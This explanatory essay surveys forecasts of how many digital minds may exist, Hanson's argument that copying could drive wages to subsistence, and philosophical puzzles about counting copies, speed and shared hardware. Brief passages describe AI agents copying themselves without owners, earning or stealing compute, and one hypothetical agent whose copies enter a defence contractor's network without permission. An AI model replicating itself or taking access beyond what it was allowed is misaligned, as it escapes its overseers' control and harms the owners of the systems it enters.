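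Shiller's estimate from chip supply starts with the total computing power of the world's AI chips, which reaches about 3 × 10^25 operations a second by 2050 in the middle scenario. If digital minds got 0.01 to 0.1 percent of this power, and each needed at least as much as a small language model and at most as much as a human brain, 3 million to 20 billion could run at once. Overall, Shiller concludes that hundreds of millions could exist by 2050, with an uncertainty of several orders of magnitude.

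The demand estimate counts products that people own, while the supply estimate counts minds that are running. Shiller expects a virtual friend to run for about six hours a week, so one machine could run 28 of them if their owners took turns. A virtual researcher might run all year at ten times human speed. The number of digital minds is therefore a poor guide to how much hardware they need. The count itself is also uncertain, because no one has settled how to tell one instance from another.

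The demand model also leaves out reproduction. Shiller notes that some AI systems might have no owner or assigned task, and that without regulation some of these "free agents" might copy themselves. If a thousand of them doubled in number every year, there would be about a billion after twenty years, roughly the model's median estimate for all other uses combined. They would have to earn or steal enough computing power to run on, so the forecast depends on whether people allow them to get it.

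### What experts expect

Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including researchers on digital minds, AI researchers and policy experts, philosophers and professional forecasters. They defined a digital mind as a computer system that is capable of subjective experience and can be benefited or harmed at least roughly as much as a typical human. The median respondent gave a 90 percent chance that such minds are possible in principle and a 73 percent chance that someone will eventually create one. The median estimate of the chance that this will happen was 20 percent by 2030, 40 percent by 2040, 50 percent by 2050 and 65 percent by 2100.

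Caviola and Saad warn that people who think digital minds are likely or important were probably overrepresented among their respondents. The median estimate of the chance of digital minds by 2040 was about 50 percent among digital minds researchers and among AI experts, but 15 percent among professional forecasters. There were only seven forecasters, so the difference is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to treat 40 percent as a consensus.

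Asked to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, the median survey respondent expected digital minds to match the combined welfare capacity of a thousand humans after one year, a million after two, a billion after five and a trillion after ten. Welfare capacity is how much a mind could benefit or be harmed, so a few minds with very intense experiences could count as much as many ordinary ones.

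If each digital mind had the capacity of one human, these medians would imply that the population doubles roughly every five weeks in the second year, every four months over the next three years and every six months over the five after that. Few respondents may have predicted exactly this path, since each median comes from a separate question. A minority expected much slower growth. Among respondents who didn't answer "never", the average time to reach a trillion was almost 500 years.

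A digital population could grow fast at first, mainly because training an AI system takes far more computing power than running one copy. A company that had just trained the first digital mind could use the same machines to run thousands or millions of copies. Some respondents also expected strong demand, or thought that digital minds might want to copy themselves. The possible bottlenecks they named included computing power, capital, energy, weak demand and regulation.

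The question is conditional on someone creating a digital mind by 2040, which matters a great deal. If that happens, making digital minds is probably fairly easy, or happens as a side effect of ordinary AI progress, and more would soon follow. Someone who held all the median views would still think it more likely than not that there will be no digital minds in 2040.

Shiller's numbers can't simply be added to this picture, because a billion virtual friends could have all the right traits and no experiences. If the friends all run on similar software, probably either nearly all of them are conscious or nearly none are, so a 50 percent chance of consciousness doesn't justify halving the count. The survey's definition, by contrast, leaves out systems that have experiences but much less capacity for welfare than a human. One respondent expected these systems to become so numerous that their total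 capacity for welfare would match humanity's within a year or two.

### Chips or electricity?

The likely electricity demand supports Shiller's doubt that hardware will be the main limit. If digital minds used 0.1 percent of the chips in the middle scenario for 2050, they would need about 6.5 gigawatts even at the efficiency of the 2025 Nvidia chips that Shiller uses as a benchmark. A few large power stations could supply that.

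One argument from the survey responses is that a trillion digital minds at 10^15 operations a second each would need 10^27 operations a second, and that the world might have the equivalent of this when the first digital mind appears. This assumes that each year the computing power used to train AI systems grows 4.6-fold and algorithms become three times as efficient. But the computing power used for training can grow faster than the world's supply of chips if companies devote a larger share of their chips to training. In Shiller's middle scenario, all the AI chips in the world in 2050 would provide only about a thirtieth of the 10^27 operations a second needed.

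Electricity would be an even tighter limit at first. At Sharma's figure of 10^12 operations per joule, running a trillion such minds would take 1,000 terawatts, about fifty times all the energy humanity uses. Shiller says chips' energy efficiency is improving by around 40 percent a year. If that rate continued for twenty years, a trillion minds would need a little over one terawatt, about a third of the world's present electricity. So a trillion by 2050 is not physically absurd, but it would require two more decades of rapid improvement in chips and a very large share of the world's electricity.

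Chip production was already growing faster than the middle scenario assumes when Shiller made the forecast. In that scenario, annual spending on AI chips rises tenfold between 2025 and 2032, from about $100 billion, or roughly 40 percent a year. Shiller reports that the revenue of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, had grown by 500 percent in two years, more than doubling each year. Epoch, a research organisation that tracks AI, estimated that the total computing power Nvidia could supply was doubling every ten months, whereas the world's output in the scenario takes about 14 months to double at first.

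Two years of fast growth are weak evidence about 2050, because in the scenario growth levels off long before then. If the world ended up with ten times as many chips, Shiller's supply estimate of 3 million to 20 billion minds would rise to between 30 million and 200 billion. The demand estimate would hardly change. The extra chips would mainly make electricity a problem sooner. If the supply of computing power doubles every year while efficiency improves by 40 percent, the power needed for each year's new chips grows by about 43 percent a year, doubling in about two years.

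## Would copying drive wages down to subsistence?

Someone has to pay for the machine that each new digital mind runs on. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson argued that the copies could pay for themselves out of their future wages. If he is right, a lack of money would not limit copying until wages had fallen so low that a new copy could barely cover its own costs.

### Why a few willing uploads are enough

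Hanson asks readers to imagine an upload who works as a contract lawyer and doesn't care whether there are more minds like her. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her job, her spouse and her paintings, and the copy would start from scratch. Hanson thinks the lawyer might agree if she expected the copy to find its life worth living, which would depend on whether it could earn enough for some minimum standard of living.

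The copy would not need a gift to get started. A lender could pay for its brain and body, and the copy could repay the loan from its wages. If contract lawyers earned well above the lawyer's minimum, the copy's life could be worth living despite the debt. The lawyer might enjoy the company of copies or dislike the competition, which would change the lowest wage at which she would agree to be copied, but she would keep agreeing as long as wages stayed above it.

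Each copy adds to the supply of contract lawyers, so the wage falls. Most uploads might stop making copies while the pay was still comfortable, but those willing to accept less would continue until the wage was close to the lowest that any capable upload would work for. By then there would be more contract lawyers than ever, but many of the original ones would have lost their jobs, and a large fraction of the lawyers would be copies of one person. Wages would fall more slowly in trades that no upload had learned, but they would still fall, because lenders could also pay to train uploads.

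Copying might stop at what Hanson calls a values limit, where almost no capable upload thinks a copy is worth making at the going wage. Otherwise it would continue to the subsistence limit, where any lower standard of living would reduce minds' productivity so much that they could not afford even that lower standard. Hanson accepts that people with today's values would stop well above subsistence. But he expects those values to become rare, because the uploads willing to make copies at the lowest wages would have the most copies. Lenders would speed this up by looking for capable people with the most extreme and pliable values, who would be the most likely to repay.

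Hanson expects this process to favour lineages that earn the highest long-term return on their money, rather than simply the poorest minds or the keenest copiers. A lineage that made copies just because it liked having them would grow quickly and then lose out. One that was too reluctant to copy would also lose out. Minds could keep some leisure if it made them more productive. Hanson also measures wages per unit of work produced, so a brilliant upload with expensive tastes could outcompete a frugal but slow one.

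All of this assumes that uploads decide whether to be copied. If owners could copy them without asking, the uploads' values would not limit copying, and it could continue until wages fell to subsistence.

### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 workers each earn 100, and a digital mind needs 1 to keep working. Suppose also that the wage falls with the square root of the number of workers, so quadrupling the workers halves the wage.

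| Workers | Wage | Total wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 |
| 4,000 | 50 | 200,000 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 1,000,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 1 | 10,000,000 |

If nobody would agree to a copy that earned less than 50, the population would stop at 4,000. If a single upload would accept a wage of 1, her copies could raise the population to 10 million and would make up more than 99.9 percent of all workers. The wage per worker would then be 99 percent lower than before copying began, while total wages would be 100 times higher.

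The workers would have nothing left over from those larger total wages, because each would spend its whole wage on hardware, energy and upkeep. The gains would go to whoever owned what the workers needed. Economists often assume that output is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of capital, which gives the same pattern of wages. Workers then receive half of all output, and the owners of capital, such as factories and land, receive the other half. If capital stayed fixed, the owners' income would also rise from 100,000 to 10 million.

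Total income would then rise 100-fold to 20 million, but average income would fall from 200 to 2. Subtracting the 10 million spent on keeping the workers running would still leave about 50 times as much as before.

### Could the copies be paid for?

At recent hardware prices, lenders could afford to finance copies if minds needed only modest computing power. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) assumes that a brain does about 10^15 operations a second. At the hardware prices it gives, a computer that fast would cost about $15,000. A copy that earned $50,000 a year and paid $1,750 for electricity, as in the last section, could pay for its computer in about four months.

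The wage at which lenders would stop lending is harder to work out, because a computer loses value as newer ones get cheaper. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) includes this loss in the return an investor needs. If computer prices halve every two years, as Hanson assumes, and interest is 5 percent, a computer has to earn about 40 percent of its price each year, or $6,000 for the $15,000 machine. With electricity included, copying would remain worthwhile until the wage fell to just under $8,000 a year, and that threshold would keep falling as hardware improved.

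A more detailed emulation might need 10^18 operations a second. At the same prices, it would cost nearly $8 million a year to run, and no one would pay that much for a copy of an ordinary contract lawyer. So whether copies could compete with human workers depends heavily on how much computing a mind needs, which is still unsettled.

In 1998, Broderick and Hanson also debated the cost of a copy. In *Re: overpopulation - more*, Broderick wrote that copying uploads was so drastic that almost any outcome would be plausible. Hanson replied that the main prediction of subsistence wages "remains unchanged" whatever the hardware was like.

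That holds for uploads as long as copying is cheap enough to be worthwhile. The effect on human workers, however, depends heavily on how much a copy costs to run. They would hardly notice the competition if a copy cost $8 million a year, but if it cost a few dollars, wages would fall too low for them to live on.

Lenders would also need a way to collect their money. Hanson suggests that they could refuse loans to any upload whose copy had deliberately defaulted, or lend to a whole family of copies at once, but the law would have to allow this. A five-year loan to a copy that earns 50 could also easily fail if copies financed by other lenders pushed the wage down to 5 in the second year. Cautious lenders would therefore want quick repayment, which would slow the growth in copies but not stop it while the wage still exceeded the cost.

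### Would copies agree to limit their numbers?

In a footnote, Hanson says his argument requires enough willing uploads that they can't effectively conspire to keep wages high. He thinks some families of copies would let a central body decide how many members to have. Those families could then charge more than the cost of one extra copy, much as software companies do to recover the cost of writing a program.

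In the worked example, such a family could not raise wages by much. A family that supplied every worker and maximized its income after upkeep would stop at 2.5 million members. The wage would then be 2, which is twice the subsistence level but only a fiftieth of the original wage. If ten equal families competed, each choosing its own size while taking the others' sizes as given, the wage would be only about 5 percent above subsistence.

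Limiting the number of workers would work better in a trade where the value of extra workers fell quickly. If multiplying the workforce by ten cut the wage to about an eighth, a single family could earn the most by keeping the wage at ten times subsistence. But the high wage would give other families a reason to learn the trade.

A family could also live well by owning capital and having few members. Broderick quotes Hanson as saying that someone who limited their copying might turn a nest egg into "fabulous wealth" and leave it to a few descendants. But most minds would not belong to such families, as a commenter pointed out on *Superintelligence 18*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. If every family had the same resources, those that chose to have many members would still contain most of the population unless they were rare, so most minds could be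 poor even if most families were rich.

### Would copies inherit the willingness to work for little?

Hanson expects a copy to inherit its original's values much more reliably than a child inherits its parents'. The copy might later change its mind about being poor, and Hanson thinks members of a million-copy family would try hard to differ from one another, including in their values.

That drift would not necessarily protect wages. A lender who wanted another contented low-paid lawyer could copy a backup of the first one instead of a later copy who had grown resentful. Selection would then mainly mean picking the right people from the early uploads. Hanson suspects that human values are already varied and flexible enough for this, so producing suitable workers would not require drugs or torture.

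How much selection it would take depends on how many people are willing to have copies of themselves work for low wages. Another commenter on *Superintelligence 18* pointed out that if a large fraction were willing, employers would not have to search hard. Hanson also expects minds that treat the end of one copy as little worse than forgetting a drunken party to do well, because they could make risky copies that would probably fail but might bring large returns.

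Broderick doubted that uploads would stay as fixed as this argument assumes, because as software they might rewrite their own code and link themselves directly to other minds. An upload might remove its willingness to be copied, but another could remove its dislike of poverty, and lenders would prefer the second. Linking minds is a stronger objection, because minds that merged might no longer be separate workers competing for wages.

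### Would the demand for labour keep up?

Adding workers does not always lower wages. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, asks readers to imagine a second Earth with the same workers, tools and land as the first. Total output would double, and wages would stay the same. Economists call this constant returns to scale. Copying minds lowers wages if another input to production does not grow with them.

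Barnett thinks ordinary capital could be the scarce input in the short run. The supply of computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would take a huge amount of planning and many permits. But the new workers would also build factories and invent better technology, so he thinks wages could plausibly rise for many years. In the long run, he expects land and energy to run short and innovation to slow as it nears physical limits.

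Barnett, writing about AGI, which he defines as AI that can replace humans in every kind of work, guesses there is a 1 in 3 chance that human wages will fall below what a human needs to survive within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. In Malthus's world, starvation would eventually have reduced the number of workers and brought wages back up to that level. But if machines could do the same work more cheaply, starvation wouldn't remove them, so wages could stay lower.

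How far wages fall also depends on how quickly extra work loses its value. If the wage in the worked example fell with the tenth root of the number of workers instead of the square root, the number of workers would have to grow 10^20-fold to bring the wage from 100 to 1. Starting from eight billion, a population using 20 watts each would need all the Sun's power long before that, when the wage was still about 3. But minds would then compete for the limited energy and push up its price, so the cost of subsistence would rise towards the wage.

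#### Hanson's growth model

Less than three months after his exchange with Broderick, Hanson announced a formal model of the same idea in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998). He again predicted near-subsistence wages in his 2016 book about uploads, *The Age of Em*.

In the 2001 version of the model, output depends on labour L, computers M, other capital K and the general level of technology A:

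Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

Labor, L, is the number of human workers plus the number of machines intelligent enough to replace them. While such machines cost too much to be worth building, computers help people do their jobs, and wages rise as the economy grows. Once the machines are worth building, no employer will pay a human more than it costs to have a machine do the same work. Wages then fall as fast as computer prices.

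Hanson sets α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. They add up to less than 1, so output would less than double if all the inputs doubled. With computer prices halving every two years, the economy doubles every 16 years before the machines arrive and every 18 months afterwards. At those later rates, output would grow about 8,000-fold in twenty years. The number of machine minds would grow about 8-million-fold, and the wage would fall to about a thousandth of its earlier level.

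The change might be fairly sudden. In one of Hanson's examples, machines take over one type of job after another, going from a quarter of all job types to three quarters in four years. Human wages would continue to rise if humans kept a large enough advantage at some jobs, or if customers insisted on humans for certain services, perhaps for the status of having a human servant. If human labour kept 5 percent of the economy in this way, wages would grow with output, and the economy would double every 27 months instead of every 18.

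#### Wages tied to the price of computing

Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about human wages. In his model, AI can eventually do every kind of work if it has enough computing power. A worker's pay then can't exceed the cost of the computing power needed to do the same job. If a therapist charged more than that, a clinic would use AI instead.

Human workers' share of income falls to almost nothing as the supply of compute grows. Restrepo cites an estimate that the economy could eventually perform 10^54 operations a second. Even if it reached only 10^47, which the Sun could power at Landauer's limit, eight billion human brains at a generous 10^18 operations a second each would provide less than one part in 10^19 of the total.

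Yet total wages in the model are at least as high as they were before AI. Restrepo explains this by imagining that a small group of workers moves to a zone without AI, where they could produce what people used to produce and earn their old wages. In a competitive economy that already uses its workers as well as possible, the move cannot increase output. The workers must therefore produce at least as much outside the zone, and they earn what they produce.

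The argument requires compute and human skill to be the only scarce resources. If the zone also needed land or energy, it would compete with the AI economy for them, and Restrepo accepts that wages could then fall. He adds that people's combined income from wages, land and other such resources would still rise. A worker who owned no land would gain little from that rise.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, consider Restrepo's assumption of constant returns strong, because materials such as rare earth minerals could remain scarce. They also question whether workers would gain from further automation. Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that has none, but today's economy is already partly automated, and wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert parts of a job.

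Hanson's and Restrepo's models differ mainly in what happens to the value of compute. Hanson assumes that computers keep getting cheaper compared with other goods, and that people keep building them until an extra one earns only enough to cover its cost. In Restrepo's model, the value of extra compute levels off because output grows in proportion to compute and nothing else is scarce. Human wages follow the value of compute in both models, so they fall towards zero in Hanson's and level off in Restrepo's.

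Restrepo treats AI systems as equipment, but his result is much worse for digital minds. If a job pays exactly what the compute to do it costs, a digital mind that rents that compute has nothing left over and lives at subsistence, even if the same wage would buy a human a comfortable life. A mind that needed less compute than its rivals could keep the difference, but only until copies of it filled the market.

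Digital minds could be stuck at subsistence even if land and energy never ran short, because anyone who could profit by adding another worker would do so. If chip factories could not keep up, the price of hardware would rise and chip owners would get the profit instead. Minds that owned their hardware would do well, because they would not have to spend their wages renting it.

#### Newer models of human wages

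*Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) gives human workers some hope. It finds that in a competitive economy with constant returns, the highest possible wage depends only on the amount of capital per worker. Labour's share of US income fell from 67.8 percent in 1987 to 58.4 percent in 2019, and the paper estimates that further automation would lower this share but raise average wages.

A new AI system counts as capital for human workers and can raise capital per worker. A digital mind that has to earn its own living is better counted as a worker, so each new copy would leave less capital for every other worker unless investors built factories and tools at the same pace.

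*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) finds that human labour income need not disappear even as machines take over almost all tasks. The remaining human work could become productive enough to offset the loss of tasks, or ordinary capital could grow enough to do so. In their review of the economic theory, Trammell and Korinek find that wages could rise or fall, depending on returns to scale, the importance of natural resources and the direction of technical change.

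### What would happen to humans?

People who lived only on wages could be ruined in Hanson's scenario, while those with even modest investments might become rich. Suppose the original 1,000 workers in the example are humans who own all the capital between them. An average person starts with a wage of 100 and a capital income of 100. After the copying, they earn a wage of 1 and a capital income of 10,000. The income of someone with no capital falls from 100 to 1. A person with a hundredth of the average holding would break even, with a total income of 101 both before and after.

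This is roughly why Hanson expected most people could gain. They could own shares in the firms that lent money to uploads, and stop working "yet get richer and richer". He advised readers who might live to see uploads to diversify their investments, save more and look for ways to sell a fraction of their future wages for other assets. In his 2001 model, human consumption can rise rapidly even as wages collapse, if humans keep a constant share of all capital. The economist Bryan Caplan agrees, writing in *What the Future Holds* that humans would continue to consume well above subsistence while far more numerous intelligent machines earned only enough to survive.

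In a passage from *Superintelligence* quoted in *Superintelligence 18*, Bostrom imagines a poorer future in which most humans might be "idle rentiers who eke out a marginal living on their savings". A rentier lives on income from property. These people would live in a world with superintelligent machines, anti-ageing medicine and virtual reality, but might be unable to afford any of them.

The post's author doubts that this is especially likely, and argues that humans should do well if they have some investments, keep most of their property and do not multiply too fast themselves. The last condition matters because, in the worked example, if the human population also grew 100-fold while capital stayed the same, the average person's capital income would fall from 10,000 back to about 100.

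Rising prices could also leave people worse off even if their incomes stayed the same. Barnett points out that if a growing number of AIs pushed up the price of land, food could become very expensive. Landowners would gain, but a pensioner who relied entirely on fixed payments could go hungry. Barnett stresses that low wages need not mean low living standards, because people could also receive dividends, welfare payments or charity.

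Hanson's scenario depends on people owning the right assets before wages fall. He recognised that many people might fail to diversify and later demand help, and said that governments would do better to tax uploads and copies than to ban them. The bioethicist James Hughes called the scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia". In his 2006 exchange with Hanson, Hughes said he owned mutual funds but still felt that unaccountable elites controlled his future. He asked whether Hanson meant that everyone in rich and poor countries should be given shares, and said he would welcome that.

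Hanson replied that he was describing what would happen, not what he wanted. He argued that uploads could earn far more than it cost to create them only if someone prevented the vast majority of possible uploads from existing. He also questioned who should count as poor. Each copy of a much-copied upload would have little money, but all the copies together might be very rich. A human might have far more money than any one copy and still be poorer relative to what a human needs to survive.

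Hughes's worry about power is harder to answer with this kind of economics, because Hanson and Restrepo both assume in their models that owners keep what they own and workers get what they produce. Thompson and colleagues warn that the owners of AI companies could gain overwhelming political power and stop paying workers on those terms. In that case, someone with a few shares might not receive much of the new wealth either.

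The uploads might also refuse to support the humans. Hanson thought this unlikely, and compared it to children refusing to repay their student loans or short people rising up to kill the tall. Such revolts are rare when groups live and work together, so he advised letting uploads take part fully in society and not treating them as property. But the comparison with short people leaves out two features of the worked example. The copies outnumber the humans by 10,000 to one, and they spend their whole wage on staying alive while the humans live on dividends.

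## What counts as one more digital mind?

Counting or limiting a population requires deciding what counts as one member. This is easy for humans because each person has one body. But a digital mind can be stored on one disk, run on a thousand machines, and stop on any of them without affecting the rest.

Suppose an accounting firm trains a digital tax adviser and saves it as a single file. On the filing deadline, the firm runs 1,000 instances for an hour, each with a different client, then deletes 999 and leaves one running. The firm might have employed one mind that day, or 1,000, or one mind with 999 branches that each lasted an hour. A law that limited the firm to 100 minds would have prohibited this if the instances counted as 1,000 minds, but not if they counted as one.

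### Four possible units

The simplest method is to count stored programs. If a firm runs many instances of one tax adviser program, they count as one mind. But a program that nobody ever runs would count too, even though it has no experiences. A limit on stored programs would also let the firm run a billion instances of its adviser.

Counting running instances gives 1,000 advisers during the hour and one afterwards. This is the natural unit for asking whether hardware is scarce, since each instance needs processors and power, but the result depends heavily on when the count is made. If the last adviser keeps working, the average over the 24 hours from the start is about 43.

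Persons are harder to count because, as Shulman and Bostrom note, it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the person it came from. All 1,000 advisers remember the same training and have an equal claim to be the one who went through it. They can't all be strictly identical to that adviser, because they would then be identical to one another. Within a minute, one of them knows about Mrs Patel's rental income and the others don't. So either the copying produced new persons, or a person can branch. Hanson expected uploads who copied themselves at different times to produce a "zoo" of minds with varying degrees of similarity, and thought people would need richer concepts of identity to deal with it.

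Counting hours of experience does not require deciding who had them. The advisers have 1,000 hours of experience in total before the deletion, and the survivor adds one more for each hour it keeps running.

| Unit | During the hour | After the deletion | Over 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored programs | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Running instances | 1,000 | 1 | 43 on average |
| Persons | 1 or 1,000 | 1 | 1 or 1,000 |
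| Hours of experience | 1,000 | 1 per hour | 1,023 |

The best unit depends on what the count is for. Shiller distinguishes the number of individuals from the amount of cognitive work they do, their importance for welfare and their effect on society. His forecast counts individuals by the roles they play for users. If one model on one group of chips provides virtual friends for a hundred people, he counts a hundred friends. He would presumably also count 1,000 tax advisers if one model advised 1,000 people on their taxes. Caviola and Saad considered whether to build an assumption about how to count digital minds into their survey, though such an assumption matters less for combined welfare capacity than it would for a head count.

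Courts need a way to count AIs so that they can hold someone responsible. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine an AI agent that makes 17 copies of itself to speed up a home internet connection. The copies work with AIs from other companies, and something in the group connects to a defence contractor's network without permission. When the FBI arrives three months later, some of the AIs no longer exist, and it is unclear whether the original and its copies were one agent or 18. Counting models, instances or conversations doesn't reliably help, because the AIs in a group may share a goal or work against each other.

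Arbel and colleagues propose a corporation that humans own and AIs run. An AI would need the corporation's digital certificate to sign contracts or spend money on its behalf. Since a lawsuit could take away money and computing power that the AIs running the corporation need for their goals, they would have reason to share control only with AIs that had the same goals. A court could then fine the corporation without knowing how many AIs were inside it. This might work well for liability, but the number of corporations would be a poor measure of how many minds could suffer, since one corporation might contain a single mind or a million.

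Related instances might also share rights and responsibilities, as Bostrom and Shulman (2023) suggest in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*. People are already responsible at 60 for contracts they signed at 20, and two instances of an adviser that separated an hour ago have far more in common than a person's 20-year-old and 60-year-old selves.

### Exact copies

The tax advisers think different thoughts because they have different clients. If the firm put all 1,000 in identical virtual offices with identical virtual clients, and the computers added no randomness, they would all have the same thoughts at the same time.

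In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) asks whether two brains in exactly the same conscious state have two experiences or one. He calls the first answer Duplication and the second Unification. He treats the number of persons as a separate question, since one person might conceivably have two identical experiences at once.

Bostrom argues for Duplication partly on ethical grounds. Suppose someone is about to copy a brain in severe pain. On Unification, the copy would add no pain, so suffering would be no reason to object to making it. He finds it far-fetched that torturing someone could be less wrong because an exact copy of the resulting brain state exists somewhere else.

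The problem would be worse in an infinite universe, where chance would almost certainly produce every possible human brain state somewhere. If Unification were true, nobody could cause any pain or pleasure, because every experience would exist anyway. Infinity is also a problem for Duplication, since adding one pain to an infinite number leaves the total infinite. But Duplication still implies that a torturer causes a pain that would not otherwise have occurred.

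Unification would also make it harder to learn from observation. Astronomers measure the radiation left over from the Big Bang at about 2.7 kelvin. In a large enough universe, a few observers will measure 3.1 by mistake, but a reading of 2.7 is still good evidence because far more observers get the right answer. If identical experiences counted only once, Bostrom argues, the right answer would be no more common than the wrong one.

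These arguments show that Unification has unwelcome consequences, not that it is false. Bostrom replies that the consequences for ethics and evidence are part of what gives the question its meaning. Someone who accepted Unification could look for another reason not to copy a brain in pain, but Bostrom thinks any such reason would be less natural than saying that the copy adds more pain.

Bostrom also points out that, on Unification, your brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight because it had entered a state no other brain had ever been in. It might stop two minutes later because its next states had already occurred in another galaxy. This is probably the hardest consequence to accept, since the other galaxy need not affect your brain at all.

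The only explicit opinion Bostrom found in the literature favoured Unification. The philosopher Arnold Zuboff imagined two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, receiving the same inputs. A surgeon swaps small pieces between them until all the matter has changed places. If you were one of the brains, you would end up at the other end of the table, even though you didn't move at any particular moment. Zuboff concluded that you must have been at both ends all along. Bostrom answers that there could be two identical streams of experience throughout, whichever brain we say has moved.

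Bostrom and Shulman adopt Duplication in their 2023 propositions, which they put forward "very tentatively". They hold that two independent runs of a program produce twice as much experience as one, even on the same computer. If so, someone who wanted to produce as much happiness as possible could design one very happy hour and run it on every available machine. On Unification, running it on more than one machine would add no happiness.

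A designer could get around Unification by giving each copy a slightly different view from the window. Every experience would then be new and count in full. The two positions disagree sharply about exact copies but hardly at all about near copies. The dispute also wouldn't matter much for most working minds, because their experiences would diverge almost at once.

Exact copies might still exist for safety. Engineers sometimes run a program on three computers at once so that two can outvote a faulty one. If a hospital did this with a digital surgeon and the machines ran independently, the staff would think they had one colleague, but if Duplication is true, there would be three times as much experience as with one machine.

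#### When one mind becomes two

Bostrom describes a computer made of copper wires that runs a conscious mind. An engineer splits every wire and component lengthwise, puts insulation between the halves and then moves them apart, leaving two computers that run the same program. Bostrom argues that the second mind appears when the insulation goes in, rather than when the halves are moved apart, because once insulated, each half could respond to different inputs without the other.

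The change could also be gradual. If the engineer insulates one component at a time, more and more of the experience comes to exist twice. Bostrom thinks there could even be a fraction of a mind. If every component gives the right output only with a certain probability, a lucky run might still go through all the right steps. He suggests such a run could contain, say, 0.85 of a mind. A pain in it would feel as bad as usual, but there would be less of it, in the sense that there is less pain when one person has a headache than when two do.

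The neuron-replacement argument, which Karnofsky uses to defend the consciousness of uploads, is weaker if the amount of experience can fall while its character stays the same. A person whose neurons were replaced by electronic devices could then lose some experience without noticing. Bostrom raises this objection against a version of the argument by the philosopher David Chalmers. The objection doesn't show that uploads would lack experience, but it means that an upload might not count as a whole mind.

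### Speed

Hardware that runs 1,000 minds at human speed could instead run one mind roughly 1,000 times as fast, until further speed becomes expensive. The fast mind would live through nearly six weeks in one hour of clock time.

Shulman and Bostrom argue that subjective time is the right measure of how much someone gains from a longer life. On this measure, the fast mind has as much life as the 1,000 slower minds combined. The later *Propositions* similarly holds that running a computation twice as fast produces the same experience.

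One reason to think clock time isn't what matters is that a mind can't tell how fast it is running unless it checks something outside itself. If clock time were what mattered, an owner could make a digital mind's toothache half as bad by running the mind twice as fast, without changing any of its thoughts or feelings.

Philosophers have not settled the question, however, and the Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* lists it among the open problems in measuring welfare. Mogensen, in *Welfare and felt duration*, notes that a minute sometimes feels much longer or shorter than it is, and that digital persons might experience time very differently from humans. But an hour in a waiting room can feel like three without containing three hours of thoughts. The toothache example supports counting how much a mind goes through, but it leaves open whether a dull hour counts as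 more life than an absorbing one.

Even if the amount of life is the same, one fast mind is a very different population from 1,000 slow ones. It would probably have one vote instead of 1,000, and it would live 80 subjective years in 29 days. Hanson thought that uploads might go mad or become less able to learn after a few hundred or a few thousand subjective years, and a mind this fast could reach the lower figure in a few months.

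A limit on the number of digital minds would do little to control how much they run in total. A firm allowed ten minds could run each at 100 times human speed and get about as many hours of work and experience as from 1,000 minds at human speed.

### Many conversations on the same chips

Today's chatbots already make it difficult to say what one instance is. Companies usually send each message to whichever server has room for it, so two messages in the same conversation may go to different machines. Each server also works on many conversations at once. Its chips load part of the language model, use it in calculating the next piece of text for dozens of replies, and then load the next part. The conversations share the model and the chips, but each has its own text and intermediate results.

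Suppose the tax adviser is a language model, and ten groups of chips handle all 1,000 clients at once. The number of advisers could be one (the model), ten (the groups of chips) or 1,000 (the conversations).

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) reports that he also considers the model, the hardware running it and a virtual instance spread across several machines, but finds the entity tied to the conversation most convincing. The forum post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* repeats his comparison with an Amazon shopping cart: the customer has one cart, even though machines around the world may keep track of what is in it.

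On this view, each client has a separate adviser. But Chalmers is asking what users talk to, and he describes it as a "quasi-agent" with "quasi-beliefs". Each customer can have a separate shopping cart without any of the carts being conscious, so the comparison gives little reason to expect a conscious mind in each conversation.

Shiller (2025) takes up the question of consciousness in another paper, *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*. Suppose the calculations behind one chat would produce a conscious mind if a computer ran them alone. Shiller asks what happens when a cluster of chips mixes them with the calculations for many other chats. One answer is that the cluster contains many minds, and another is that it contains at most one. He considers both positions coherent and sees no clear way to choose between them. If each of the ten groups of chips is such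 a cluster, the firm has either up to 1,000 conscious advisers or at most ten.

Bostrom's copper computer example gives some support to the higher number, because the conversations can vary independently. If Mrs Patel changes her question, the other clients still get the same advice. But each half of the copper computer had a complete set of parts, while a conversation separated from the shared chips would have nothing to run on.

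In work on what he calls enbrainment, Shiller describes a condition that a system meets when the parts that carry out its calculations belong mainly to it. A human brain would meet this condition, but a chat on shared chips would not. If sharing hardware did prevent separate minds from forming, a company could create 990 more advisers just by giving each client a dedicated machine, even though the clients would get the same advice as before.

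Existing ideas about minds may not apply to these systems. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) suggests that talk of consciousness in such cases would have to allow for a fragmented sense of time and a fractured self. A client might ask one question at 9 a.m. and another at 5 p.m., and the adviser would run for only a few seconds each time. Even if each conversation had its own mind, a million open conversations might contain very little experience.

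### Deletion and replacement

A population can stay the same size while its members live very short lives. Suppose 1,000 machines each run one mind at human speed, and their owner replaces every mind after an hour. In a year, 8.76 million minds would live and die, although there would never be more than 1,000 at once. If each mind lived for 80 years instead, only 12 or 13 would die in a typical year. Either way, the population would have 1,000 years of experience each year.

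Shulman and Bostrom think economic pressure could push owners to replace digital minds quickly. A company can delete an outdated mind and immediately use the hardware for the newest edition. The deleted mind might have lived for centuries if someone had paid to keep it running.

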